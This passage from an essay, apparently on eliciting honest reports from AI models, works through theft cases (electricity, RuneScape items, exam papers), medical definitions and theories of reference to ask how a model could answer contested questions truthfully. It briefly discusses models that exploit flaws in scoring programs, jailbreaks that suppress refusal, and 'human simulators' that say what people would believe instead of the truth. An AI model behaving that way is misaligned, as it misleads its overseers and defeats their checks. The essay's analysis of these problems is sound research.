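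The Hoge Raad, the Dutch Supreme Court, reached the opposite result on 23 May 1921. A dentist in The Hague had stopped his electricity meter from time to time and used the current without paying. Dutch law defined theft as taking a *goed*, roughly a good or item of property. Dommering (2013) reports in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest* that the court held electricity to be a *goed* because people can control it. The judges added that current has a certain independent existence and has value, since producing it takes money and effort and the producer can sell it. They held that the theft article was meant to protect what people own.

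The Dutch judges relied on control and value, and everyone in the German cases already knew that power companies could control current and sell it. The Dutch reasoning didn't depend on what physicists had learned since the first German ruling, including the existence of the electron, which J. J. Thomson identified in 1897. English law reached the same result as the German courts long after physicists understood electricity. In 1975 a court held that electricity isn't property under the Theft Act 1968, which has a separate offence of dishonestly using it.

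So a model with a complete theory of electricity still couldn't determine whether taking it is theft. It would also need the statute's wording and purpose, and the rules on how far judges may extend it. These differed between the countries. The courts' opposite results prove that the physics didn't settle the matter for both courts. They don't prove that either law was unsettled beforehand, because *goed* is a broader word than *Sache* and the courts may both have been right about their own law.

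Even the German statute makes a distinction that has no obvious basis in physics. Read literally, it covers someone who clips a private wire to the mains, but perhaps not the Dutch dentist, who seems to have drawn his current through the ordinary wiring. Dommering thinks the dentist stole ticks of the meter rather than energy, because the voltage in a wire is available to every subscriber and switching on a light doesn't make any of the electrons the subscriber's own.

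### Exam questions and a virtual amulet

In 1976, a magistrate in Liverpool dismissed a charge of theft against Paul Moss, an engineering student who had got hold of an exam paper and read it. Because he meant to return the paper, the prosecutors had accused him of stealing the confidential information in it. They lost again on appeal in 1978. According to *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* (1978), a newspaper report of the appeal, Mr Justice Smith said that a layman would call this cheating but that there was no property in the questions. A summary of *Oxford v Moss* explains the ruling by classing confidentiality as a right *over* property rather than a right *in* property.

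That hardly explains the result, and later judges have explained it better. In *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), an English judgment about a video game, the Court of Appeal noted that the original judgments were brief and shed little light on their rationale. It justified the result on the grounds that knowledge exists in a person's head, whether or not anyone has written it down, and that a person who learns something from you doesn't deprive you of it.

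The Dutch court had meanwhile had to apply *goed* to several more things that its legislators had never imagined. Dommering traces the line of rulings, two of which (1982 and 1996) concerned embezzlement, where the code uses the same word:

| Year | What someone took | A *goed*? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Electricity | Yes | People can control it |
| 1982 | Money in a bank account | Yes | The function of money in society |
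| 1995 | A PIN code | No | It is a combination of digits in a person's mind |
| 1996 | Data copied from an employer's disks | No | The holder doesn't necessarily lose control when someone else gains it |
| 2012 | An amulet and mask in an online game | Yes | They had real value, and the player lost his exclusive control of them |
| 2012 | Call minutes and text messages | Yes | Their economic function in society |

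In September 2007, two players of RuneScape, a fantasy game in which players collect treasure, took a 13-year-old player to one of their homes. They hit and kicked him, threatened him with knives, made him log in and moved his amulet and mask to one of their accounts. AP's *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012) reports that the defence lawyer argued that the items were neither tangible nor material and contrasted them with electricity. The Hoge Raad upheld the conviction on 31 January 2012 and ordered 144 hours of community service.

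The judges accepted that the items were virtual but thought they could still be a *goed*. The boy had spent time and effort acquiring them, all three players valued them, and he had lost them. The judges added that borderline cases can easily arise, where something has features of both a *goed* and mere data, and that the answer then depends heavily on the circumstances and on how the judge weighs them. Whether a sample is gold, by contrast, doesn't depend on the judgment of the chemist who tests it.

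Some Dutch lawyers were unhappy with the ruling. Jagex, the game's maker, owned everything in it. Arno Lodder, in *Dutch Supreme Court 2012*, observes that an owner normally loses something in a theft, while Jagex lost nothing. Dommering complains that the court keeps changing its criteria, from control to social function and back, so nobody can predict which it will use next. He would have preferred a conviction for extortion and threats, which would have been certain. He also thinks the court confused two institutions. He thinks RuneScape treasure has its value within the game, just as a chess piece has its powers only within the rules of chess, even if a few people trade the treasure for money outside.

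This criticism uses Searle's account of institutional facts, which Thomasson also builds on. On her principle, something is property if it meets the conditions the group accepts as sufficient. But here two groups had accepted different rules. The players had accepted terms under which Jagex kept ownership, and Dutch society had accepted a theft law that protects possession as well as ownership. The Hoge Raad applied the theft law, as a criminal court presumably must.

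### Gold pieces in Cambridge

English judges faced a similar question about the same game. Prosecutors allege that Andrew Lakeman, who worked for Jagex, broke into 68 players' accounts, took about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them for bitcoin and ordinary money. Jagex put the gold's trading value at £543,123. Before any trial, the defence asked the judge in Cambridge to rule that gold pieces aren't property and so can't be stolen.

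The judge agreed. He asked whether gold pieces are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of them necessarily gets in the way of someone else's. He thought they weren't, because Jagex can create an endless supply and one player's wealth doesn't stop another from getting rich.

On 14 January 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed this. The judges replied that paper clips are also all alike and can be made in unlimited numbers, but each one is still property. A gold piece is rivalrous, because once one player spends it, nobody else can. They added that the test of rivalrousness comes from civil law and doesn't decide what counts as property in theft. Under the Theft Act, property covers anything that people would say can be stolen "as a matter of normal use of language", unless there is a good reason to exclude it, as there is for pure information.

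The lawyers had discussed what gold pieces are made of. When one player gives a gold piece to another, the software deletes some code in the first account and writes new code in the second, so strictly nothing moves. The judges said this was immaterial because the question was about the gold piece as a functional thing, not the code that produces it. They therefore set aside the obvious candidate for the hidden essence of gold pieces, if they have one.

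Other courts have appealed to microscopic facts. In 1991, English judges had to apply a statute on damage to tangible property to computer hacking, so they treated the hacking as damage to the magnetic particles on a disk. Parliament effectively reversed that decision. In 2015, the Supreme Court of New Zealand held that security-camera footage of a rugby player, which a bar worker had copied, was property, partly because digital files are physically present on the storage medium, even if nobody can detect them with the unaided senses. The Court of Appeal saw some force in academic criticism of that reasoning. Remembering an exam question presumably leaves a physical trace in the student's brain too, so a hidden physical presence can't distinguish the footage from what Moss took. The Dutch ruling of 1996 had also reached the opposite conclusion about copied data, although disks store data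 in much the same way in both countries.

In both cases, the judges used physics to show that an existing requirement was met. None of these courts examined undisputed thefts to find out what underlying nature they share.

The UK Parliament has avoided defining such a nature. Under section 1 of the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, something can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a "thing in possession", such as a bicycle, nor a "thing in action", such as a debt. This removes one argument against treating digital assets as property and leaves the courts to decide which of them qualify. The Law Commission, which drafted the Act, had written that most in-game purchases were very unlikely to meet the existing requirements. The commission can be right about that even though gold pieces can be stolen, because the Act concerns rights in civil law and theft is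 a matter of criminal law.

### Blood pressure and body fat

In November 2017, the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and several other bodies lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. The first number is the pressure when the heart beats and the second is the pressure between beats, and a person qualifies if either number meets the threshold. Paul Muntner and colleagues applied both definitions to the same national survey data from 2011 to 2014. The share of American adults counted as having hypertension was 31.9 percent under the old definition and 45.6 percent under the new one, a difference of about 31 million people.

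The share of people for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3 to 36.2 percent. The older guideline already recommended drugs for some people below its threshold, such as those with diabetes. For most of the people it added, the new guideline recommended changes in diet and exercise rather than drugs.

Researchers had made discoveries about blood pressure in the meantime. In the SPRINT trial, published in 2015, doctors treated more than 9,000 people at raised risk of heart disease, aiming for a systolic pressure (the first number) below 120 in half and below 140 in the rest. The group with the lower target had about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but more fainting and kidney injury. Large earlier studies had found that the risk of dying from heart disease or stroke rises steadily from a systolic pressure of about 115, with no jump at 130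 or 140.

Risk rises smoothly with blood pressure, so nothing in the curve marks the point where disease begins. The American experts chose a point after weighing the benefits of treating people earlier against the drawbacks. European cardiologists had the same trials and kept 140/90 when they revised their guideline in 2018, and the American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the new American guideline. A patient with a reading of 134/84 therefore had hypertension under the new American guideline but not under the European one. As with electricity, bodies with the same science reached opposite results, but this time they were applying the same word.

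Doctors usually diagnose obesity when a person's body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is at least 30. In January 2025, a commission of more than fifty experts convened by *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed replacing this diagnosis with two categories. People have clinical obesity if excess fat is already impairing their organs or their ability to carry out daily activities. People with preclinical obesity have excess fat and usually a higher risk of illness, but their organs still work normally. The commission counts only clinical obesity as a disease. It also wants doctors to confirm the excess fat, for example by measuring the waist, because body mass index doesn't distinguish fat from muscle.

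Some of this rests on discoveries, such as how fat around the airway interferes with breathing during sleep and how often body mass index misclassifies people. Whether a particular woman's heart is failing because of her weight is also a matter of fact, and a model might detect it before her doctor does. But the experts agreed by a formal consensus procedure, rather than discovered, that a person whose organs work well despite a high risk isn't ill. The commission's rule resembles Boorse's view that disease is impaired function, but it also counts difficulty with everyday tasks.

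Under the American blood-pressure guideline, by contrast, risk can be enough for a diagnosis. Most people with a reading of 134/84 feel fine and have organs that work normally, but they are diagnosed with hypertension because of what may happen to them later. Under the obesity commission's rule, many of them would have "preclinical hypertension" instead. The commission could have followed the heart specialists and counted obesity as a disease whenever the risk was high enough. I can't think of a measurement that would show which group was right. Each may have chosen sensibly for its own purposes, since a hypertension diagnosis mostly leads to cheap treatment, while an obesity diagnosis can lead to surgery or expensive drugs.

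An honest reporter can easily answer "does she have hypertension?" given the guideline the doctor uses. A human simulator might still get it wrong if the blood pressure cuff was faulty. "Is she ill?" is harder, because the two groups have different rules for people who are only at risk.

### Moore's kinds and Hart's park

The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks judges can discover what legal words apply to. In *A Natural Law Theory of Interpretation* (1985), he adopts Kripke and Putnam's causal theory and applies it to "death", among other examples. People long regarded someone as dead once the heart and breathing had stopped. But a person pulled from a freezing lake may be in that state and still recover with the right treatment. By the old definition, this person died and came back. Moore says the person was never dead, because "death" refers to a real kind of event that people understood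 imperfectly. A judge applying a statute about the dead should therefore follow the best current theory of death, even if the drafters had different tests in mind.

Moore doesn't limit this to biology. He is a moral realist, so he thinks words such as "cruel" can also name something judges may discover. In later work he added functional kinds, whose members share a purpose but not necessarily a structure. This is the version that would suit theft. Perhaps theft law exists to protect people's control over valuable things that one person loses when another takes them, and "theft" names any dishonest violation of that control.

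In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a toy car with an electric motor. Hart borrowed Waismann's phrase "open texture" for this feature of rules, and gave two causes for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in all of them. When they wrote the rule, they decided that peace in the park mattered more than the convenience of driving through it, but they didn't consider whether it also mattered more than children's pleasure in toy cars. Hart thinks an official who now has to choose between peace and the children's pleasure is making a little new law.

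The rulings on theft support Moore more than Hart's followers might expect. His functional kind fits most of them, including those on the amulet, the gold pieces and the exam questions. The three countries that disagreed about the word all ended up punishing people who took electricity. Courts also convict defendants for things they did before the ruling, which is easier to justify if the judges discovered what the law already covered. The Cambridge judge's argument about endless supply looks like a mistake, as the paper clip example showed, and a reporter that treated every disputed case as open would have missed it.

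But this function isn't hidden. The Reichsgericht's judges knew that electricity was valuable and that power companies were losing it. They acquitted anyway because criminal law is also meant to let people know in advance what they can go to prison for. The two purposes conflicted, and no further fact about theft determined which should take priority. Hart's park example is very similar. Moore could reply that there is a moral truth about how to balance the two purposes, and that one court found it. If so, a reporter would need a correct moral theory before it could translate "theft", and we have seen how hard it is to say what makes a moral translation correct.

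Medical cases divide in a similar way. When bacteriologists identified the cause of tuberculosis, they could correct earlier diagnoses, as Moore would expect. But doctors who diagnosed high blood pressure at 140/90 before 2017 had at most chosen a less useful threshold, and nobody could say they had misdiagnosed 31 million people.

### The cases that never reach a judge

Disputed rulings are a bad guide to how often "theft" is unclear. If a man takes a bicycle from a garden and the police find it in his shed, nobody appeals to a supreme court about whether bicycles are property. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle civil disputes when the outcome is predictable, so the cases that go to trial are disproportionately close ones. Something similar applies to appeals about the meaning of a criminal statute. In 2012, AP reported that courts around the world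 had heard only a handful of cases about virtual theft.

The sample can also understate how common unclear cases are. Many never reach a judge because the sum is small, the parties compromise or nobody notices the problem. If a signer's authority may have lapsed, for example, the company will often just have someone else sign again. The law reports therefore show that hard cases keep turning up as technology changes, but not whether a reporter would meet one every day or every ten years.

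A word's legal meaning can also differ from its ordinary meaning. English criminal law treats illegal drugs as property, so one dealer can steal them from another, although no civil court would help the victim get them back. Parliament's 1971 definition of property for criminal damage covers only tangible things, but the definition for theft, in a different statute, is not limited in this way. The Court of Appeal said that the meaning of "property" varies with its context. Its test of normal language brings the legal meaning closer to the ordinary one for theft, but the judges applied the test themselves, without asking any ordinary speakers.

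One of the rulings it relies on, *R v Hinks*, affects the courier directly. The House of Lords held in 2000 that a person can steal something even if the owner validly transferred it to her under civil law, provided she acted dishonestly. Suppose the SmartVault is in England and the signer in variant B turns out to have had full authority. The diamond then has a new owner, but it could still have been stolen, and prosecutors would ask whether the recipient had been dishonest. The signer's authority may decide whether the staff can get the diamond back, but it may hardly matter to whether they should call the police. The staff could ask "was it theft?" with either question in mind, so the honest reporter would have to find out which they meant.

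## What language models show about these words

A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The text includes statutes, rulings, medical guidelines, crime reports and many arguments about who owns what, so the model learns the word "theft" from how people have used it.

If "theft" refers to theft when a model produces the word, the SmartVault's staff can treat the model's answer about the courier as true or false, as they would a colleague's. But the word might refer to nothing, or to something else. Suppose a human simulator used "theft" for whatever looks like theft on camera. Its answers would then all be true, and nobody could say it was wrong about the forged papers.

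### Ants and a text message

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anyone. Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts a friend the same sentence. He is wrong, because Gödel proved this, and the only sentence Luke has read about Peano contained the same mistake. But his message is still about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other people to Peano himself.

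A model trained on the line that Luke read could produce the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen think its output looks more like Luke's message than the ants' trail, because the model learned from words that already had a history of referring to things. They don't claim to have proved this. It depends on whether a model belongs to the community of people who use the name, and they admit that this is hard to say.

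Kripke also required a learner to intend to use a word for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who names their pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't have this intention, so their use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects to Mandelkern and Linzen on this basis, arguing that a model that can't intend to defer to other speakers can't borrow their reference.

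Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to answer the objection while assuming that models have no mental states. He thinks Kripke required an intention only to exclude people who knowingly depart from the standard use of a name. A person can ensure continuity by intending, when they learn the name, to use it as others do, and by not forming a contrary intention later. Koch argues that training ensures the same continuity for a model, because engineers build models to go on using words as they are used in the training texts. He concludes that the names in a model's output refer to what they refer to in ours, but leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything.

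### From "Obama" to "money"

Koch extends the argument from names to what Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms. Such a term applies to whatever stands in a certain relation to a sample in the actual world. Something is water, for example, if it is the same liquid as the sample. The kind need not be natural, so Koch includes "woman", "money" and "point guard", citing Haslanger's objective types in support. If he is right, a model's word "money" applies to the same things as ours.

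To treat "theft" this way, we would have to define it as the same ___ as the takings in the sample. "Crime", "wrong done to an owner" and "breach of the company's rules" could each fill the blank, but they would group new cases differently. Koch's argument doesn't settle which to use, because it concerns how reference passes from one user to the next. On that argument, the model inherits whatever earlier speakers had settled, along with any gaps they left. If those speakers hadn't settled whether the signer in variant B still had authority, training on their texts won't have settled it either.

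Still, the argument helps with the worry about the human simulator. If a simulator's word "theft" has inherited our referent, its answer that nobody stole the diamond in variant A is a false statement about theft, not a true statement about how things look on camera. The same may hold for a reporter that only outputs "yes" or "no", because the staff's question supplies the word.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that history alone fixes even what "water" refers to. The word's history explains why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since XYZ plays no part in that history on Earth. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because every sample of H2O that people called "water" also contained oxygen. Ostertag considers adding that speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only of pure H2O when they talk about science. But chemists' own use varies.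 A chemist will accept the ordinary mixture of isotopes for a warm water bath but not for an isotopically sensitive experiment.

The qua problem arises again here, and it is worse for "theft", because each theft in the word's history was also a taking, a loss and usually a crime. Koch could reply that the people who wrote the training texts had intentions and deferred to lawyers, so they selected the kind and the model inherited their selection. That seems right wherever they did select one. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would stop models from referring if they could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't need deference, but he doubts both.

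### Reciting Swahili

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green agrees with Koch that models' words refer but doesn't think Koch has shown why. He objects to Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Models learn words from statistics about where they occur, which doesn't appear to be how people learn them. People in those texts also describe a beach ball in front of them as red, apologise and give warnings, and Koch doesn't claim that models can do these things.

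Green relies instead on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, with sensitivity to its grammar. Someone could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a Swahili noun and the second a verb, and the sentence would still mean that the dog barks. If dust happened to settle into the same letters, it would mean nothing. Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words carry their usual meaning.

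This account covers words that nobody baptised, such as "every" and "must", and it covers "theft" without needing a theory of kinds. But someone who recites a Swahili sentence may have no idea when it is true. Green shows that a model's sentence has a meaning, but the model may still choose the wrong sentence.

Two of Green's examples also show how the usual meaning can leave a question open. If "Aristotle" refers to both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis in the training texts, the name is ambiguous in the model's output unless the context settles it. And "the metal is not warm enough" has no definite meaning until we know whether people are keeping a plate of food warm or working iron. Green expects the people in the conversation to supply that purpose. "Safe" depends on purpose in the same way, as we saw with the insurer and the museum, which had different limits on risk.

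Mandelkern and Linzen suggest in a note that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make the meanings of its words less determinate than those of one person's words. This is a practical problem for "theft", because a model's training texts may well discuss the opposite German and Dutch rulings on whether taking electricity is theft, and use the same English word in discussing both.

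### What "democracy" traces back to

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy point out that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and natural-kind words. Baggio and Murphy accept that every word has a causal history. The history of "Peano" ends in a man, but they think those of "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" end in concepts that organise people's knowledge, feelings and actions, not in entities or events in the world. "Here" and "us" also require a speaker with a location and companions. Baggio and Murphy therefore think the causal account applies to an important but narrow class of words.

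They may be too quick to say that the history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to anything in the world. It leads back to Athens, where women and slaves couldn't vote. But people who now say that a state isn't a democracy unless women can vote haven't discovered anything about the hidden nature of Athens. The history of "love" leads back to people who loved their children, their spouses, their country and their food. Both words have real samples, but the samples don't determine which new cases the words apply to. "Theft" is in the same position, because its history includes many real takings, as well as statutes that legislatures kept changing.

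Baggio and Murphy go further and hold that people, not words, refer to things. On their view, the difference between Luke's message and the ants' trail lies in the reader's mind. They still want people to be able to check a model's output for truth, so they suggest saying only that the output is about something. An AI's summary of physics papers can be about electrons even if the AI can't refer to them. But an honest reporter needs more than being about something, because "the courier's removal was theft" and "it wasn't theft" are both about theft.

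Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, also keeps the chain of uses but thinks reference requires more. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge whether they are referring to Paris by whether they distinguish it from other places, answer questions about it and accept corrections. Rhee thinks models may have a limited, derivative kind of reference, which depends on people's dealings with the world and takes the form of numerical relations inside the model. This explains how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas when both uses are in its training texts.

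### Identical copies and a slammed door

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares five positions in this debate and defends a sixth. They differ on whether models grasp relations between words, such as that a car is a vehicle, whether they also have reference, and what gives it to them:

| Position | Relations between words? | Reference? | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
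| 1 | No | No | |
| 2 | Yes | No | |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Structure inside the model that resembles the world's |
| 4 (Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch) | Yes | Yes | Links through the training texts to earlier speakers |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | Feedback from people |
| 6 (Søgaard) | Yes | Yes | Both internal structure and outside links |

Søgaard argues against the fifth position by imagining a model that already handles dialogue so well that further training with human feedback changes none of its parameters. The fifth position implies that the resulting chatbot would refer and the original model wouldn't, even though the two are identical. If people then copied both, some of these identical copies would refer and others wouldn't.

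His argument against relying on history alone is more useful here. Two models learn from the same texts, in which "Benny slams the door" is the only example of someone slamming a door. One learns to predict "door" from "slams" and the other learns to predict it from "Benny". The first obviously understands the sentence better, but the fourth position gives no reason to say so, because both models have exactly the same links to human speakers.

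Søgaard therefore gives some weight to models' internal representations. Researchers have found that a model's word representations are similar enough in structure to representations from other languages, and from images, that researchers can match them with little or no supervision. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it connects representations with each other, not directly with the world. He thinks colour words may naturally get their reference this way, while names get theirs through chains of speakers.

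"Theft" doesn't fit either case well. Ownership isn't visible in an image the way colour is. A researcher who matched the English word with its German and Dutch equivalents would probably find a close correspondence, since all three occur near words for police, thieves and missing property. But that match would hide the disagreement about electricity. Structural similarity can show that a model has learned roughly what theft is, but not how it would decide a new case.

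### Asking a chatbot about a trampoline

In a case about an in-ground trampoline, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the United States, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. In another case, he asked it about "physically restrained". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes these experiments and one by Joshua Deahl, a judge in Washington, D.C. In an animal-cruelty case, Deahl asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for more than an hour on a 98-degree day, to test a claim about common knowledge.

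The argument for using language models to interpret legal texts is that courts usually give words their ordinary meaning, and models learn from ordinary language. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) adds that dictionaries don't always capture how ordinary citizens understand a legal text, and that judges don't have the time or money to keep polling the public. A model is also quick, and it can use context to distinguish between the meanings of a word like "bat".

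According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, a judge who does this assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption, but the first matters at least as much for words like "theft". If it is open whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle under a park's ban on vehicles, a plain "yes" won't be correct even from a better model.

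There is also evidence against the second assumption. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested how stable models' judgments of ordinary meaning are and whether they match native speakers'. The judgments changed with the wording of the question and with the family and size of the model. Some models of particular sizes gave answers that correlated with people's, but only for some wordings. The probabilities that models assigned to possible answers were no more reliable than the answers themselves.

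Even a good correlation between a model's answers and people's would be weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Suppose 60, 40 and 20 percent of people call three disputed takings theft, while a model gives "theft" a probability of 90, 80 and 70 percent. The correlation is perfect, but "theft" is the model's most likely answer in all three cases, and a majority of people give that answer only in the first.

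People are sensitive to wording too, since their verdicts on the catoblepas changed with the statement they saw. But this sensitivity creates an extra difficulty when a model reports to staff. If the model answers "yes" when the staff ask whether the courier's removal was theft, and "no" when they ask whether the word "theft" covers it, the difference didn't come from its beliefs about that night. The staff would notice only if they asked in several ways, and they would then know only that at least one answer was wrong or that the question was open.

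In 2025, Luxi He and colleagues studied a related problem in rules written for AI systems. Using 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they measured how consistently a panel of interpreters applied the same rule. Consistency improved when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules, and also when they added instructions for interpreting them. This is useful for a company that wants predictable behaviour, but rewriting a rule changes it, so better agreement afterwards doesn't show what the original rule required.

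### One hundred and twenty-three opinions about safety

Companies often train and test models on people's judgments of whether a reply is safe. In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues published DICES, a dataset meant to preserve disagreement among those people. It keeps each person's answers, along with details such as age and gender, instead of reducing them to one correct label. In one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. In 2025, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues collected similar judgments of about 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images, and found that people from different demographic groups differed in what they saw as harmful.

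A smaller panel would hide much of this. Suppose 40 percent of people would call a reply unsafe. If a company asks three people at random and records the majority view, the label will be "unsafe" only about 35 percent of the time. A model trained on many such labels would learn partly from chance differences in who was asked.

Raters can disagree for several reasons, and we can't tell which from a label. Two raters may expect different consequences from the same reply, in which case one of them may be mistaken and a well-informed model could identify which. They may accept different levels of risk, as the insurer and the museum did. Or they may have different concepts, as people do even of penguins. Only the first kind of disagreement would disappear if everyone knew all the facts.

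### A direction for "harmful"

Researchers can also look for these concepts inside a model. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. When they shifted a model's internal state in the direction associated with harmfulness, it treated harmless requests as harmful. Shifting it toward refusal tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgment of harm. They also found that some tricks for getting past a model's safeguards make it less likely to refuse but leave that judgment in place.

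This is encouraging for an honest reporter, because it suggests that a model can represent a verdict that its behaviour doesn't reveal. But the researchers found the direction using the kind of requests that companies train models to refuse, and it may not carry over to the case of the two drugs that each save 80 patients in 100. The answer there depends on the baseline, and an accurate representation of harmful requests might not include one.

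### Eleven hours or 270

The meaning of "cheating", a contested word, affected a result from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

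The two extremes presumably come from counting a cheated task as a failure, which lowers the estimate, or as a success, which raises it. If a model gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, people can agree on what it did and still disagree about whether it completed the task. The answer depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who wants to know how much useful work the model can do should probably count a failure, while someone worried about its ability to defeat safeguards may be more interested in the success.

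The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, but that ratio doesn't measure how vague "complete" is. If few of the test tasks are as long as the estimate, changing the score on a handful of them can change the estimate a lot. METR's result still shows that a number that looks purely technical can depend on a word whose meaning is unsettled. A reporter that answered "11.3 hours" without mentioning the scoring would omit what a reader most needs to know.

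### Perfect agreement with people who are wrong

Even if engineers fix the sensitivity to wording and a model then agrees with people about every case in a large test, it could still be a human simulator. People and the model usually judge each case from the same description, so the model has no relevant information that the people lack. In those conditions, the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers, as they do on the easy cases in ARC's training data.

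The honest reporter and the human simulator give different answers when the model has information that people lack. Suppose that of 100 removals from the vault, 90 are lawful and 10 used forged papers that only the model has detected. People who see the footage and the papers say that none of the 100 was theft. The simulator's answers match theirs in all 100 cases and the honest reporter's in 90, so the test would favour the simulator. If auditors then expose the forgeries and the same people answer again, the reporter's original answers match the new ones in all 100 cases and the simulator's in 90.

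Experimenters can stage this by hiding facts they already have and revealing them later. Such a test would catch a reporter that says what the first audience would conclude, but not one that predicts what people would say once the experimenters had told them everything. That second reporter would do well in every staged test and fail where the model has information that the experimenters lack.

Koch's argument makes this problem more pressing. He says that a model's words refer because training makes it keep using them as the people who wrote its texts did. But people who don't know that the papers for a transfer were forged will write that it was lawful. A model that copies their use of words closely enough will repeat that mistake, and its word "lawful" will refer to exactly what theirs does.

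## Standards that could replace causal history

A model that copies how people use "lawful" also copies the gaps in their use, so the word's history may not settle variant B. The staff still want an answer, so the honest reporter needs another standard of correct translation for such cases.

There are five main candidates. The reporter could describe the underlying facts and leave people to classify them. It could defer to a named authority, apply the word according to its function, or use a definition that people agreed on in advance. Or it could answer as people would if they knew the facts and had thought about them.

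The courier case tests all five standards. In variant A, someone forged the transfer papers. In variant B, the signer's one-year term had ended. An officer would stay in post until someone else took over, but the company's rules don't settle whether the signer was an officer. In variant C, the owner ordered the removal.

### Reporting the facts

The reporter can avoid the word "theft" and describe what happened that night in words that everyone involved would apply in the same way. In variant A, it reports the forgery, and in variant C, the owner's order. In variant B, it reports that the signature is real, that the year ended at midnight, that nobody had replaced the signer, and that the rules don't cover this situation. The staff then decide whether to call it theft. ARC handles the strawberry that an AI makes from scratch in the same way.

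But the reporter has to choose which facts to mention. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, imagines a surgical robot with a plan that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. An owner who has never heard of molecular handedness might ask only whether the organs are sound, and the reporter could truthfully say yes. Nobody would mind the same physical change to a diamond, so it is worth mentioning for the dog only because of what people want from dogs.

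A defender can reply that the reporter should mention any fact that would change people's answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for cleaning up training data. They would train an AI critic to point out how a confident human judgment might be wrong, and they expect this to be relatively easy for a system that can predict both the truth and people's judgments. Such a critic would probably save the dog. But it has to predict how people would classify a case if they knew more, and that ability is most of what a reporter needs to answer as informed people would.

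Another worry is that no vocabulary is completely neutral. Rudolf Carnap tried to rebuild science from precise descriptions of experience in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (The Logical Structure of the World), and Flint cites the attempt as a sign of how hard neutrality is to achieve. Even "signature" and "appointment" are institutional terms. This is a smaller problem for the reporter, who only needs words that nobody disputes in the case at hand, and nobody doubts that the signature in variant B is a signature.

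Scale is a more practical limit on reporting the facts. Suppose the SmartVault compares a million plans a night and the staff can read only fifty reports. Something has to classify the other plans automatically, so reporting the facts works when a person asks about one event but not when a machine searches through many plans.

### Deferring to a named authority

People often know whose use of a word they care about. The reporter can then look up that group's rules and rulings, apply them to the facts, and name the group in its answer, as in "theft under English criminal law". Under any standard the staff are likely to have in mind, variant A is theft and variant C isn't. Variant B isn't theft under English criminal law if nobody was dishonest, but under the company's security manual the answer may depend on whether the signer had authority, which the company has never decided.

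Authorities tend not to cover the very cases where people need them, as German and Dutch judges found when they first had to decide whether electricity could be stolen. The reporter can still usefully say that the question is open and that the board can settle it. It could also forecast the board's decision if it labels this as a forecast.

Sometimes several authorities claim authority over the same word. *How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger 2019) discusses marriage, which has social, legal and religious forms. For generations, people assumed that these went together. Then same-sex couples began to live as married couples in queer communities before the law recognised them, and some religious communities now refuse to count legal same-sex marriages as real ones. The three kinds of marriage may always have been different, there may be one kind that some of these communities misunderstand,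 or the three may have begun with the same content and since diverged.

A reporter that defers can say that two men were married according to their friends but not under the law of the time. The couple might answer that the law was wrong about what marriage is. A reporter that defers to the law can't allow that they might be right, because it treats the law's rule as correct by definition. This is mostly acceptable for institutional words if Thomasson is right that a group can't be completely wrong about what its own institutions are, but it is a serious fault for evaluative words. If a company's ethics committee voted that a product was harmless, a reporter that deferred to the committee would have to call the product harmless.

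### Asking what the word is for

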